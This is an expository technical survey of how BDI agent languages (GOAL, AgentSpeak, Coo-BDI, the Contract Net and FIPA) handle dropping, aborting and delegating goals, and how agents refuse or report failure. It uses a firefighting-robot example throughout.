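GOAL, a language that de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues introduced in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, uses blind commitment by default. An agent's state is a pair ⟨Σ, Γ⟩ of beliefs and goals, and no goal in Γ may follow from Σ. After each action that changes its beliefs, the agent removes the goals it now believes it has achieved. For any other reason to give up a goal, the programmer uses the drop action:

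drop(φ): ⟨Σ, Γ⟩ → ⟨Σ, Γ \ {ψ ∈ Γ : ψ ⊨ φ}⟩

Dropping a goal φ in GOAL removes every goal that entails φ, not just φ itself. If the firefighter has the goal of being at the south post with a hose connected, dropping "at the south post" removes that combined goal but leaves any separate goal of connecting the hose. GOAL does not record who requested each goal, so cancelling one commander's order could remove a larger goal that came from another commander.

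The adopt action requires only that the new goal is consistent and that the agent does not already believe it. The agent need not have any way of achieving it. If none of its actions can run, a GOAL agent skips them and its state stays the same. An impossible order therefore remains in Γ unless the programmer has written a rule for dropping it, such as this one:

B(stairs_collapsed) ∧ G(at_south) → do(drop(at_south))

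From the commander's side, a goal that the robot keeps but never acts on looks the same as a silent drop.

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues show that "dropping" a goal can mean two things. Let c → c′ be one step of the program. On the deletion view, the agent drops φ if φ is in the goal base at c but not at c′. On the satisfaction view, it drops φ if the formula Gφ ("the agent has the goal φ") is true at c and false at c′. An agent can drop a goal on the satisfaction view without deleting it, because a language may define Gφ as true only when φ follows from the goal base and the agent does not believe φ. The firefighter then stops having the goal when it reaches the post, but has the goal again if smoke drives it away, because the goal is still in the goal base. This suits a commander who wants the firefighter to hold the post, but not one who only wanted it to take a quick look at the south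 side.

They define adoption in the same two ways, as an addition to the goal base or as Gφ becoming true, and propose one rule for dropping goals and another for adopting them. A failure rule, β ⇒⁻ φ, drops the goal φ when the agent believes β. For example, an agent that wants an egg sunny side up drops that goal when it finds the egg already scrambled. The designer knows that no one can unscramble an egg, so the agent does not have to work it out. An adoption rule, h ⇒⁺ φ, gives the agent the goal φ when h holds, and h can include a request from another agent. On the satisfaction view, the agent can lose φ when h stops holding, which makes it open-minded. If h is that the commander's order stands, cancelling the order removes the goal unless something else supports it. However, an agent may adopt and drop the same goal repeatedly as h changes.

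### The goal life cycle

An agent that can only keep or delete a goal has no good way to put one aside. Harland, Morley and colleagues (2013), in *An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents*, give goals a fuller set of states. A goal is pending when the agent has taken it up for consideration but has not started on it, active when the agent is pursuing it, and suspended when the agent has set it aside. (A further state, waiting, is for goals of keeping something true, such as a charged battery.) A goal that the agent is to achieve once can change state as follows:

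| Operation | Change |
|---|---|
| Activate | Pending to active |
| Suspend | Pending or active to suspended |
| Reactivate | Suspended to active |
| Reconsider | Suspended to pending |
| Succeed, fail, drop or abort | Any state to ended |

An agent can end a goal early by dropping it or aborting it. Dropping a goal just means stopping all work on it, while aborting it means first running an abort method, which is code that cleans up after the unfinished work. In Harland and colleagues' example, a Mars rover tells mission control that it is abandoning a scientific goal, then drops it. A programmer can therefore use the abort method to report that a goal is being abandoned, which an agent that simply drops the goal would not do.

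Each goal has a success condition and a failure condition, which can include a deadline. For example, a rover's goal of exploring a rock named Soufflé fails if the rover has not finished by dusk. The agent has to keep looking for plans until one of the two conditions holds, even if its last plan finished without a fault.

The life cycle specifies what happens after an agent decides to suspend or abort a goal, but not when the agent should do so. *Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2015) explicitly leaves that question aside.

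### When the requester withdraws the goal

A receiving agent may have already done part of the work when it learns that a request has been withdrawn. Thangarajah and colleagues use the example of Alice, an office worker whose software assistant, CALO, is helping her submit a conference paper. CALO has obtained a paper number from the company's registry and asked Alice's manager for clearance to publish. Alice then finds that she cannot attend the conference and tells CALO to abort the goal. If CALO dropped the goal and did nothing else, the registry would keep a useless number and the manager might spend time on a request that no longer matters.

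Thangarajah and colleagues attach an abort method to each plan and specify the order in which these methods run. To abort a goal, the agent aborts the plan it is using to achieve it. To abort a plan, the agent first aborts any subgoals in progress, waits for their clean-up to finish, and then runs the plan's own abort method. CALO therefore cancels the clearance request before it cancels the paper number. It does not look for another way to submit the paper, as it might if only one plan had failed.

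The main difference between aborting and failing is whether the need remains. After an agent fails to do something, the need for it remains, so trying again can be reasonable. A withdrawal removes the need, whether or not the agent could have met it. Failure also spreads upward, from a subgoal to the plan that contains it, while an abort spreads downward from the goal to its subgoals.

Abort methods move forward to a stable state, for example by releasing a second robot that was holding a door. They do not try to undo what the agent has done, which may be impossible or make things worse. Thangarajah and colleagues assume that these methods never fail, but acknowledge that real ones can. If one does, their agent stops running it, so a cancellation message could still go unsent.

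Requesters may also want to pause a goal. In the 2015 version of the example, Alice first puts the paper on hold for more urgent work, and CALO withdraws the clearance request. When she returns to the paper, CALO sends a new request, and when she gives up on the conference, it aborts the goal. Harland and colleagues found that existing languages did not fully support this behaviour. GOAL could drop goals but not abort or suspend them. Jason and Jadex, another BDI platform, had operations for all three, but aborting a goal in either only dropped it.

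### Waiting, retrying or dropping

Single-minded and open-minded agents both need to judge whether a goal is possible, which is the hardest part to program. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues point out that the agent would have to reason about all its possible futures. They suggest approximations, such as looking only a certain distance ahead or considering only the futures the agent's own plans could produce.

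The second approximation is convenient for a BDI agent, which already searches its plan library, but it can lead the agent to judge a goal impossible when it only lacks a plan for it. Finding no applicable plan is especially poor evidence of impossibility, since the obstacle may be temporary or the robot's beliefs may be wrong. Even if the robot finds no relevant plan, a planner or a peer might supply one later.

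An applicable plan is weak evidence that an agent should keep a goal. Sardina and Padgham concede that their restart rule assumes an applicable plan gives good reason to expect success. If a plan can always run but never works, the agent may keep trying forever.

Waiting makes sense when the obstacle is likely to pass and the agent will notice when it does. It is a poor choice for the firefighting robot if no sensor covers the stairs, because the robot may never update the belief that blocks its plan. Retrying suits failures that depend on chance or on something the agent can change between attempts. It takes more resources than waiting, since each attempt uses time and power, and it may leave the robot in a worse position. Dropping the goal frees the robot for other work, but if the obstacle was temporary, the commander loses a receiver that could have succeeded a little later.

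Delegation strengthens the case for dropping a goal early, provided that the receiving agent reports it. When an agent working for itself gives up, it loses its goal, but a commander who hears that a firefighting robot has given up its post can send another robot. If the robot sends no message, waiting may be the better choice, because the post still has some chance of being filled.

A deadline in the failure condition limits how long an agent pursues a goal when neither side can judge whether it is possible. If the order is to reach the south post within five minutes, the firefighter can wait or retry until then and drop the goal when the time runs out. The commander may still not know what went wrong, but after five minutes it knows that the firefighter has either reached the post or stopped trying.

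## Finding another way to meet the request

Instead of waiting or giving up, a firefighting robot with no usable plan for the south post can borrow a plan from another robot, build one itself, pass the order on, or tell the commander what would have to change.

### Borrowing a plan

An AgentSpeak agent can ask another agent how it would handle an event. The question is an AskHow message, which contains a triggering event, and the answer is a TellHow message, which contains plans. Suppose that r3, the firefighter, has no plan for "fight_post" and asks r4, another firefighting robot. Under the rules of Vieira and colleagues, the exchange has three steps:

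1. r3 sends ⟨mid, r4, AskHow, +!fight_post(r3, south)⟩ and suspends the plan that asked the question.
2. If the question passes r4's test of social acceptability, SocAcc, r4 replies with all its relevant plans, PLs = {p : (p, θ) ∈ RelPlans(ps, te)}.
3. If the reply passes r3's own SocAcc test, r3 adds the plans to its library, so that ps′ = ps ∪ PLs, and resumes the suspended plan.

If r4 has no relevant plan either, it sends back the empty set. r3's library stays the same, but r3 resumes its suspended plan and can try something else. An agent with no plan for a goal therefore answers when asked how to achieve it, even though it would ignore a request to achieve it.

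r4 does most of the processing, because it may have to search its whole library and retrieve many plans. Vieira and colleagues advise programmers to let an agent process such questions only when it is not too busy. If r4 ignores the question, or r3 rejects the reply, the plan from which r3 sent the question stays suspended indefinitely. r4 also does not check whether its plans are applicable, so r3 may receive a plan that needs the same clear stairs.

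A robot needs a plan to ask a question, just as it needs one to refuse, so a robot with no plan for an order does not ask about it. In Jason, a programmer could write a recovery plan for −!fight_post that asks the question and then tries the goal again. The plan would have to check for an empty reply before retrying, or the robot would fail and ask again endlessly.

Coo-BDI, which Davide Ancona and Viviana Mascardi introduced in 2003, avoids this problem by making the question part of the plan lookup. Ancona and Mascardi (2004), in *Coo-AgentSpeak*, worked with Jomi Hübner and Rafael Bordini to bring this kind of plan exchange to AgentSpeak agents running in Jason. The programmer specifies which events should trigger a search. Mascardi, Ancona and colleagues, in *CooL-AgentSpeak*, describe the other settings:

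| Setting | Options | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted agents | A list of names | Which agents to ask |
| Retrieval policy | always, noLocal | Whether to ask every time, or only when the agent has no relevant plan of its own |
| Acquisition policy | discard, add, replace | Whether to use a borrowed plan once, keep it, or put it in place of the agent's own relevant plans |
| Timeout | Milliseconds | How long to wait for replies |
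| Access specifier, set for each plan | private, public, only(names) | Which agents may receive the plan |

When a search starts, the agent suspends the event instead of deleting it and sends AskHow to every trusted agent. At the deadline, it resumes the event with whatever plans have arrived. If none have arrived, the event fails. Each peer answers from its own library and does not ask anyone else, so the question cannot loop between agents.

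Under the noLocal policy, a robot whose only plan uses the stairs never asks whether a peer has a plan that uses an outside ladder, because its own plan counts as relevant even when the robot cannot use it. Under the always policy it would ask, but it would also send messages and wait for replies when its own plan would work.

CooL-AgentSpeak, a later version of the language, also handles agents that use different words for the same thing. In one example, a digital butler has to look after an "invitee" and asks a more experienced butler, whose plan is for a "guest". A matching service compares the two vocabularies and accepts matches above a confidence threshold, 0.9 by default. The experienced butler translates its plan into the other's terms before sending it. An agent looks for matches among its own plans before asking others, so a firefighter with a plan for "take_position" might recognise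 an order to "fight_post" without help.

A borrowed plan is someone else's program, and it will control the borrower's motors. Mascardi and colleagues point out that if agents start with only their own plans and trust is transitive, every borrowed plan comes from a trusted source. But transitivity is a strong assumption, because the firefighter may trust r4 to fight fires without trusting r4's judgement about whose plans to accept. A sound plan can also fail if the borrower cannot perform its actions or has no plans for its subgoals. In Mascardi and colleagues' household example, the domestic robots all share a standard set of actions.

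In *1000 Years of Coo-BDI*, a review of what became of the idea, Mascardi and Ancona (2012) acknowledged that wrong matches between vocabularies could have destructive consequences. They favoured an approach by Stefania Costantini and colleagues, in which an agent evaluates new knowledge before accepting it and may adjust its trust in the source, but they still considered safety and security largely unsolved. Until an agent can evaluate received plans this way, discarding them after use is the most cautious policy, because a bad plan then does harm only once. Replacing existing plans with received ones is the riskiest, since it can remove plans that work.

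### Building a plan

An agent can also use a planner, a program that works out a new sequence of actions. Meneguzzi and de Silva (2013), in *Planning in BDI agents*, describe what a planner needs: the initial state I, the goal G, and a model of every action the agent can perform. The model of an action o lists its precondition, pre(o), the facts it makes true, add(o), and the facts it makes false, del(o). If pre(o) holds in state S, performing o leads to the state

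R(S, o) = (S \ del(o)) ∪ add(o)

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from I to a state where G holds. The simplest planner tries each action whose precondition holds, then each action possible after that, until it reaches G or runs out of new states.

An agent would naturally call a planner when it has no applicable plan. The planner can then try to achieve either the goal itself or the missing condition of a relevant plan. For example, if debris blocks the stairs and the firefighter can move debris, a short plan to clear the stairs makes its existing plan usable. The agent then still relies mostly on the stair plan its programmer wrote, and the planner has less to search.

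Some planners inside BDI agents cannot help with an unfamiliar order. Sardina, de Silva and Padgham (2006) gave BDI agents a formally defined way to look ahead in CANPLAN, which uses hierarchical planning to break a task into smaller ones with the methods in the library. This can help a robot avoid a plan that would lead to a dead end, but it cannot find a plan that the programmer did not specify. *First principles planning in BDI systems* (2009) therefore adds classical planning, which starts from the actions themselves, and uses it to produce abstract plans that draw on the programmer's knowledge of the domain. Xu, Bauters and colleagues (2018) continue this work in *A Formal Approach to Embedding First-Principles Planning in BDI Agent Systems*. Many of the earlier systems leave the programmer to decide when to call the planner.

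Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete even when a problem has only a fixed set of true-or-false facts, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Borrowing a plan from a peer may be quicker if the peer has already done the search. Mascardi and Ancona report that Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck proposed combining planning with plan exchange for this reason.

When a planner reports failure after a complete search, it has proved only that no sequence of the listed actions leads from the listed facts to the stated goal. The goal may still be possible, because the programmer may have left out an action or the robot's beliefs may be wrong. Planners also commonly treat any fact missing from the initial state as false, as AgentSpeak does with missing beliefs. A planner that stops because it has run out of time has not shown whether the listed actions could reach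 the goal.

Some planners can prove that a problem is unsolvable and produce a certificate, a proof that another program can check. This would show a commander that the firefighter's search was thorough, but not that its beliefs were right. According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), such certificates verify that a problem is unsolvable without explaining why. Hybrid systems combine discrete choices with continuous quantities such as battery charge. Planning for them is undecidable in general, meaning that no method can determine in every case whether a plan exists.

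### Passing the goal on

A receiver that cannot do a job may know another agent that can. It needs the other agent's name, some reason to think that agent capable, and enough standing to ask. AskHow can help with capability, because a non-empty reply shows that the other agent has at least one relevant plan. In AgentSpeak, the firefighter could then pass the order on with a plan like this:

+!fight_post(r3, D) : not stairs_clear ← .send(r4, achieve, fight_post(r4, D))

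The plan changes the order, since the commander asked for r3 at the post and will get r4. This is critical help on Falcone and Castelfranchi's scale, and it may disrupt the commander's other plans if r4 was already guarding the north side. r3's request to r4 can also fail where the commander's own would have succeeded, because r4's SocAcc test now checks the standing of r3, which may have no authority over an equal.

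Requests can also go in circles. Suppose r4 has the mirror-image plan, which passes the order to r3 when r4 does not believe the stairs are clear. The two robots will then send the order back and forth until one changes its beliefs. Neither can recognise the returning order from its message number, because AgentSpeak gives every new request a new number.

A hop limit stops the circling. The request carries a number, each agent subtracts one before passing it on, and an agent that receives a request with no hops left has to do the job itself or refuse. Internet routers use the same method to discard packets that would otherwise circulate forever. A limit that is too low can end the search one step short of a capable robot, while a high one allows a lot of traffic. If each agent passes the request to three others and the limit is four, a single request can produce 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 messages.

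The request could instead carry the names of the agents it has already visited. The firefighter would then see its own name as soon as the order came back. This catches every loop without cutting off long chains, but the list grows with each step and shows each recipient which agents have already turned the job down. AgentSpeak messages have no field for a hop count or a list of names. In Jason, a programmer could add either as an annotation on the goal, and the goal would still match existing plans.

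If r3 has accepted the order and then passes it to r4, r3 remains responsible to the commander for the south post unless the commander releases it and accepts r4 in its place. If r4 agrees to take the order, its commitment is to r3. This means r4 will report a failure to r3, and the commander will send any cancellation to r3, so r3 has to relay both.

AgentSpeak does not enforce any of this, and once r3 has forwarded the order, it keeps no record that it still owes the commander anything. Each extra robot in the chain is another place where a failure report can get lost. If each robot relayed failures 90 percent of the time, a report that had to pass through three robots would reach the commander only about 73 percent of the time.

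Griffiths and Luck (1999), in *Cooperative Plan Selection Through Trust*, argue that cooperation always carries some risk because other agents are unpredictable, and consider what an agent needs to know to weigh that risk when it chooses a plan. Passing a goal on makes the risk harder for the commander to weigh, because it then depends on a robot it did not choose. A safer alternative is for r3 to tell the commander that r4 may be able to achieve the goal. The commander can then use its own authority, check what r4 is already doing, and receive any failure report directly.

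### Telling the requester what would have to change

The remaining option is for the agent to work out why it cannot fulfil the request and tell the requester. Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010), in *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, developed a method for this after working on a household robot whose sensors often failed. If the robot's vision system missed an object on a table, its planner could not find a plan for a task that needed the object. The researchers wanted the robot to explain the problem to its user.

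They define an excuse as a change to the initial state that would make the task solvable. The change may add objects but not remove them, and it may not alter any fact that could directly make the goal true. Otherwise the robot could always give the excuse that the job was not already done. They also exclude changes to the goal, because ignoring part of a goal is not usually an excuse for failing to achieve it.

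For example, suppose that r3 is in the lobby and a locked fire door separates it from the south side. The key is in the control room, which r3 cannot reach. It has two actions:

- *unlock* requires r3 and the key to be in the lobby, and unlocks the door.
- *go(south)* requires r3 to be in the lobby and the door to be unlocked, and takes r3 to the south post.

Neither action is possible at the start, so the planner fails at once. The table shows four changes that would make the goal achievable.

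| Change to the starting facts | Plan that would then work | Status |
|---|---|---|
| r3 is already at the south post | None needed | Not an excuse, because it makes the goal true |
| The door is unlocked and the key is in the lobby | go(south) | An excuse, but not acceptable, because either change would be enough |
| The door is unlocked | go(south) | Acceptable, but not good, because r3 could unlock the door itself if it had the key |
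| The key is in the lobby | unlock, then go(south) | Good |

An excuse is acceptable if no smaller set of changes would do. It is good if no better excuse explains it, as the missing key explains the locked door. Göbelbecker and colleagues make an exception when excuses explain each other in a circle, as when two locked rooms each contain the key to the other, and count all of them as good. If several good excuses remain, a perfect one is one with the lowest weight, based on weights that the designer assigns to each kind of change.

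The firefighter can now turn the missing precondition into a counter-proposal by offering to take the south post if someone brings the key to the lobby. The commander can then send the key, choose another robot, or decide that the post is not worth the trouble. If the firefighter had replied only "cannotDo", the commander would not have known that a key was all it needed.

However, a good excuse is not always the most useful one to offer. The definition ranks changes higher if they explain other changes, whether or not the requester can make them. If the commander can unlock the fire door remotely, the lower-ranked excuse is easier to fix, so the robot should mention both. It could also offer to do part of the job, such as guarding the lobby side of the door, even though a weaker goal does not count as an excuse.

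An excuse can also expose a mistaken belief. If the firefighter asks for the key and the commander can see it lying in the lobby, the commander knows that the robot's information is wrong and can correct it. But the method changes only facts and objects, so it never reports a missing skill. A robot with no *unlock* action would ask for an unlocked door, and the commander would not learn that the robot could not use a key. Göbelbecker and colleagues concede that adding an action may sometimes be better, but there are far more possible changes to the actions than to the facts.

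To find excuses, the method gives an ordinary planner extra actions that change facts. The planner can use these only before its first real action, and their cost is set so high that the lowest-cost plan makes as few changes as possible, provided all changes cost the same. The changes at the start of that plan are the excuse, although the method may need further steps to turn it into a good one. If the number of new objects is limited, deciding whether an excuse exists is in the same complexity class as planning.

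In tests on standard planning problems with facts or objects removed, a fast search found most excuses within seconds, though some storage problems took more than ten minutes. An optimal search, which looks for the lowest-cost excuse, often exceeded the 30-minute limit. On one delivery problem, the fast search found an excuse of cost 5.5 in about one second, while the optimal search took 29 minutes to find one of cost 4.5. A robot that must respond quickly may therefore ask the commander for more than it needs, which is usually better than keeping the commander waiting.

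Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't You Do That HAL?*, argue that in complex settings an excuse may not be enough for a person to understand the problem. They instead identify the first necessary step the agent cannot reach. In their example, a customer asks for one taxi for four people, and the booking system offers two. The system could explain that any plan to carry four people in one taxi includes a step where the taxi holds three, which new city rules do not allow.

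Their method starts from simplified versions of the task that leave out facts the user may not know. It finds the facts that make the task unsolvable when added back, then returns to a slightly simpler version that still has a solution. It uses that version to extract landmarks, conditions that every successful plan must meet, and tests them in order in the more detailed version. The explanation consists of the missing facts and the first landmark that the agent cannot reach.

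If the commander does not know where the key is, the simplified task leaves out the key and can be solved by unlocking the door and going south. Adding the key's location makes the task unsolvable, and the first unreachable landmark is an unlocked door. The robot would explain that it cannot get the door unlocked because the key is in the control room. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) applies a similar idea to hybrid systems by looking for the earliest unreachable waypoint.

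In a preprint of the same work, *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019), Sreedharan and colleagues tested such explanations on people who read a dialogue about delivering a package. About 95 percent of 39 participants preferred a concise explanation based on the unreachable landmark to a list of three failed plans. In a separate test, about 75 percent of 60 participants preferred an explanation that included the landmark to one that showed only a failed plan. The tests did not measure whether people could use the explanation to fix the problem. A commander that is itself a program may do better with an excuse, because it can check each requested change against its own list of actions and carry out one it finds there.

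## Messages for refusing a request and reporting failure

When a firefighting robot has determined why it cannot take the south post, its reply needs to help the commander choose what to do next. Designers of agent languages have proposed two main sets of such replies, one in 1980 and one in 2002.

### Replies in the Contract Net

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) uses "manager" for a program with a task to hand out and "contractor" for a program that takes it on. The manager broadcasts an announcement with a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet and a deadline. Idle programs rank the announcements they have received and bid on the highest-ranked one. In Smith's simulation, programs with computing power but no sensors look for sensor stations to help them map vehicle traffic. Their announcement requires a bidder to have a sensor and be in the same area as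 the manager.

Programs normally do not reply when they cannot do a task or prefer another. A manager may therefore receive no bids for any of three reasons: every program is busy, an eligible program is idle but ranked the task too low, or no program could do the task even if idle. Announcing the task again may help in the first two cases but not in the third.

Smith's solution was to let the manager ask programs for an immediate response, which is either an ordinary bid or one of three special replies.

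| Reply | Meaning | What the manager can do if every program replies this way |
|---|---|---|
| BUSY | The program is eligible but is working on something else | Wait and announce the task again |
| INELIGIBLE | The program does not meet the conditions | Loosen the conditions |
| LOW RANKING | The program prefers other tasks | Wait and announce the task again, in the hope that the other tasks will soon be finished |

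The manager can also do the task itself once it is idle. Loosening the conditions helps only if they were stricter than the task required. If stairs are the only way to the south post, a commander that drops the stair-climbing requirement will get bids from robots that cannot get there. Smith describes what to do when all the replies agree, but mixed replies can also be informative. If one robot is busy and the rest are ineligible, the commander should wait, because the busy robot could do the job later.

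A manager that has already chosen a program can skip the announcement and send a directed award, the Contract Net's closest equivalent to the commander's order. The receiver must accept or refuse, and a refusal includes a reason, such as INELIGIBLE or NO TEMPLATE. A template is the set of procedures for handling one type of task. Smith keeps this refusal separate from the network's message that a transmission arrived garbled, so the manager can distinguish inability from a transmission error.

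A program without a template is much like a BDI agent without a relevant plan, except that it can ask for the template. A bidder can also state that it needs a certain procedure, which the manager then sends with the award. This works for anything that fits in a message, such as a procedure, but not for a sensor. The best response to NO TEMPLATE may therefore be to send the template, while the best response to INELIGIBLE is usually to find a different program. Smith leaves the choice to the programmer, but by default a manager that receives a refusal announces the task to every program.

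Smith limited replies because each one adds traffic. A program may have several bids outstanding, so it can win several tasks at once and has to queue them. Letting winners refuse would prevent this, but it would add at least one message per transaction, and many more if several winners refused in turn. Notifying losing bidders would probably increase traffic greatly. Immediate responses can also add a lot of traffic, since an announcement to 50 robots could produce 50 replies. The manager normally requests them only after repeated announcements have drawn no bids, and it can request just one kind, such as replies from programs that are eligible but busy.

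In the Contract Net, a contractor that accepts a task and then fails at it has no standard message for reporting the failure. Contractors send interim and final reports, but the programmer decides what goes in them. If a contractor breaks down entirely, the manager can detect this and announce the task again.

### Four replies in the FIPA standard

Later agent languages added general error messages. One of these languages, KQML, grew out of a research effort that DARPA, the US defence research agency, began around 1990. It has replies called "error" and "sorry". *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages* (Labrou, Finin and Peng, 1999) explains that a receiver will most likely send one of these replies when the conditions for handling a message do not hold.

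The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a Geneva-based association of companies and universities, went further. In its library of message types, FIPA (2002) defines separate messages for agreeing, refusing, failing and not understanding. The definitions use a logic of beliefs, intentions and actions:

- Bᵢ p means that agent i believes p, and Uᵢ p that i is unsure of p but thinks it more likely than not.
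- Iᵢ p means that i intends to bring about p.
- Feasible(a) means that action a can take place.
- Done(a, p) means that a has just taken place and that p was true just before. Done(a) leaves p out.
- Agent(i, a) means that i is the only agent that performs the actions in a.
- Single(e) means that e is not a sequence of actions.

In the table, i is the agent that replies (the firefighter) and j is the requester (the commander). The requested action is written a, or ⟨i, act⟩ where the formula includes the agent that would perform it. For *not-understood*, a is whatever j did that i did not understand, usually sending a message. In that formula, ιe means "the event e such that".

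| Message | What i tells j | In words |
|---|---|---|
| agree | Iᵢ Done(⟨i, act⟩, φ) | I intend to do the action once φ is true |
| refuse | ¬Feasible(⟨i, act⟩), followed by φ ∧ ¬Done(⟨i, act⟩) ∧ ¬Iᵢ Done(⟨i, act⟩) | The action is not feasible for me; φ is true, I have not done the action, and I do not intend to |
| failure | (∃e) Single(e) ∧ Done(e, Feasible(a) ∧ Iᵢ Done(a)) ∧ φ ∧ ¬Done(a) ∧ ¬Iᵢ Done(a) | The action was feasible and I intended it; I made an attempt, but the action is not done and I no longer intend it; φ is true |
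| not-understood | φ ∧ (∃x) Bᵢ((ιe Done(e) ∧ Agent(e, j) ∧ Bⱼ(Done(e) ∧ Agent(e, j) ∧ a = e)) = x) | You did something that you regard as a; φ is true |

The sender must believe what it tells the other agent. Except in the first half of a refusal, it must also not believe that the other agent already has an opinion on the matter. That half corrects the requester, so the firefighter must believe that the commander thinks the action feasible or probably feasible. φ is meant to be the reason for a refusal or failure, but the formulas express only that φ is true, not that it caused anything. FIPA concedes that its formula for *not-understood* cannot fully capture what it means not to understand.

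The condition in *agree* is useful to a receiver that has a relevant plan but cannot use it yet. A firefighter waiting for the stairs to clear can agree to take the south post once they do. The commander then knows that the robot has accepted the order and what it is waiting for. But if the stairs never clear, the robot never has to act on its agreement, so the commander should set a deadline. (FIPA has a separate message, *propose*, for a receiver that wants to make a counter-offer.)

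### Reporting failure without ever having had a plan

The formula for *failure* fits a robot that sets off for the south post and gets stuck when a ceiling collapses in front of it. The route was passable when the robot set off, the robot intended to take it, and the attempt failed.

The formula does not fit a robot that accepts the order and then finds no plan for it in its library. This robot has made no attempt, and as a BDI agent without a plan, it has never had an intention to act. It also has no good reason to believe that the action was feasible. If it sends *failure* anyway, the commander is entitled, under FIPA's definition, to believe that this robot can reach the south post or could have reached it earlier. The commander might then send the same order again.

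A refusal is closer to the truth, but the robot may no longer be allowed to send one. Under the Request protocol in FIPA (2002), the receiver first refuses or agrees. Once it has agreed, it must eventually report either success or *failure*. A robot that agrees before looking for a plan can therefore end up with no permitted reply that is true. It can avoid this by looking for a plan first. FIPA is more flexible about requests to act when some future condition becomes true. An agent that has accepted such a request and can no longer honour it should send *refuse*.

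The same difficulty arises when a robot tries a route and discovers that it was never passable. FIPA's written description of *failure* covers this case, because it implies only that the sender considered the action feasible. Under the formula, however, the sender asserts that the action was feasible. FIPA's own example seems to violate the formula. An agent reports *failure* to open a file because no such file exists, but if the file never existed, opening it was never feasible.

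Programmers would do better to follow the written description and have the agent send *refuse* if it has not attempted the task and *failure* if it has. The commander needs to know about an attempt because a robot that has tried may have moved, used up its battery or left a door open. The commander should not treat *failure* as evidence that a second attempt could work unless the reason given supports that.

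### "Cannot" and "will not"

A robot that is able but unwilling to take the south post cannot sincerely send *refuse*, because in the first half of that message the sender asserts that the action is not feasible, and it has to believe this. FIPA's library has no separate message for unwillingness, although an agent could use the general message *inform* to tell the requester that it does not intend to act.

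But elsewhere FIPA also uses *refuse* for unwillingness. An agent asked whether a statement is true should send *refuse* if it does not know or is unwilling to tell the other agent. In the Request protocol, the receiver decides whether to accept or refuse, which suggests that it has a choice. Lack of permission also counts as infeasibility, since FIPA gives insufficient privilege as a reason for refusing. In FIPA's main example, an agent refuses to reserve a plane ticket because the customer's account has too little money. This refusal is hard to classify because the agent may be unable to make the reservation, or it may have a rule against making one without payment.

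The message type alone therefore does not distinguish "cannot" from "will not". A commander that reads the formula literally will conclude that the firefighter is incapable and look for another robot, even though a higher priority or a better explanation might have persuaded the firefighter. The reason φ could show which is meant, but the sender may set it to the constant *true*, which conveys nothing. FIPA expects a cooperative agent to explain its refusal constructively, but does not guarantee that the requester will understand the explanation.

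The commander also has to be careful not to generalize from one agent's refusal. Feasible(⟨i, act⟩) concerns an action by agent i, so a refusal from one firefighter is not evidence that a robot with different equipment cannot reach the post.

### Which replies an agent has to give

FIPA requires agents to support only one message type in its library, *not-understood*. If an agent supports any of the others, it must use them as defined. An agent can therefore comply with the library and still have no way to refuse a request it understands.

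A requester that receives *not-understood* at least learns that its message had no effect. The reply suits a robot that does not recognise the vocabulary of an order, as in FIPA's example of an agent that does not know the ontology (the set of defined terms) used in a question. But a BDI agent whose plan lookup finds nothing relevant often cannot tell whether it lacks the skill or just doesn't recognise the word for it. If it sends *not-understood*, the commander will probably reword the order, and if it sends *refuse*, the commander will probably try another robot. A robot that is unsure should give the failed lookup as its reason, so that the commander can consider both options.

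FIPA's conversation protocols require more than its library does. In the Request protocol, a receiver that decides against a request must say so. A receiver that accepts may skip *agree* when, for example, the action is quick and the result will arrive before the requester's deadline. In FIPA's version of the Contract Net, every participant that does not make a proposal must refuse, and the manager notifies the losing bidders.

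This reverses Smith's preference for silence. Suppose that a manager announces a task to 50 robots and three of them bid. Smith's protocol uses five messages before work begins, counting the announcement as one: the announcement, three bids and an award. FIPA's uses 54, because the other 47 robots send refusals and the two losing bidders receive rejections. From the refusals, the manager learns that those 47 robots received the announcement and will not bid. The extra messages were a greater burden on the networks of 1980 than they are on most systems today, but they could still matter for robots that share a weak radio link in a burning building.

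Replies can fail to arrive even when every agent is required to send one. FIPA includes a deadline in the call for proposals because a manager could otherwise wait indefinitely for a participant that sends nothing. After the deadline, the manager can proceed with the proposals it has, but it still cannot determine why some replies are missing.

### Delegating a goal instead of an action

FIPA's *request* delegates an action. Its content must describe an action *a* for the receiver to do, and its intended effect is Done(*a*), meaning that the receiver has done it. A commander that wants the south side covered, but does not care how, must still name an action.

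In 2003, Federico Bergenti and colleagues published a protocol for delegating goals with FIPA's messages. The requester sends a proposition that it intends the receiver to make true, such as "a robot is at the south post". The group designed the protocol for a service on AgentCities, a network of agent platforms, and used it to point out problems with FIPA's language and with building more complex conversations from it. In *Goal Delegation without Goals*, Pokahr and Braubach write that in this kind of delegation the receiver adopts the requester's commitment and gets full control over the strategy for meeting it.

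Refusing a goal is harder to express than refusing an action. To refuse an action, the firefighter denies that one particular thing is feasible. FIPA's logic can also express that an action would lead to a goal g, as Feasible(a, g), so a literal refusal of the goal would require the firefighter to believe this:

Bᵢ ¬(∃a)(Agent(i, a) ∧ Feasible(a, g))

That is, the firefighter believes that nothing it could do would lead to g. A failed plan lookup does not justify such a strong belief. What the robot can honestly report is weaker:

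¬(∃a) Bᵢ(Agent(i, a) ∧ Feasible(a, g))

Here there is no action that the firefighter believes would work, though one may exist. The two replies differ only in the position of Bᵢ, but the commander should give up on this firefighter after the first, whereas it could send the firefighter a plan after the second. FIPA's *refuse* corresponds to the first reply.

When to report failure also depends on whether the sender requested an action or delegated a goal. One unsuccessful attempt may be enough to report failure on an action, but not on a goal if the receiver still has other plans to try.

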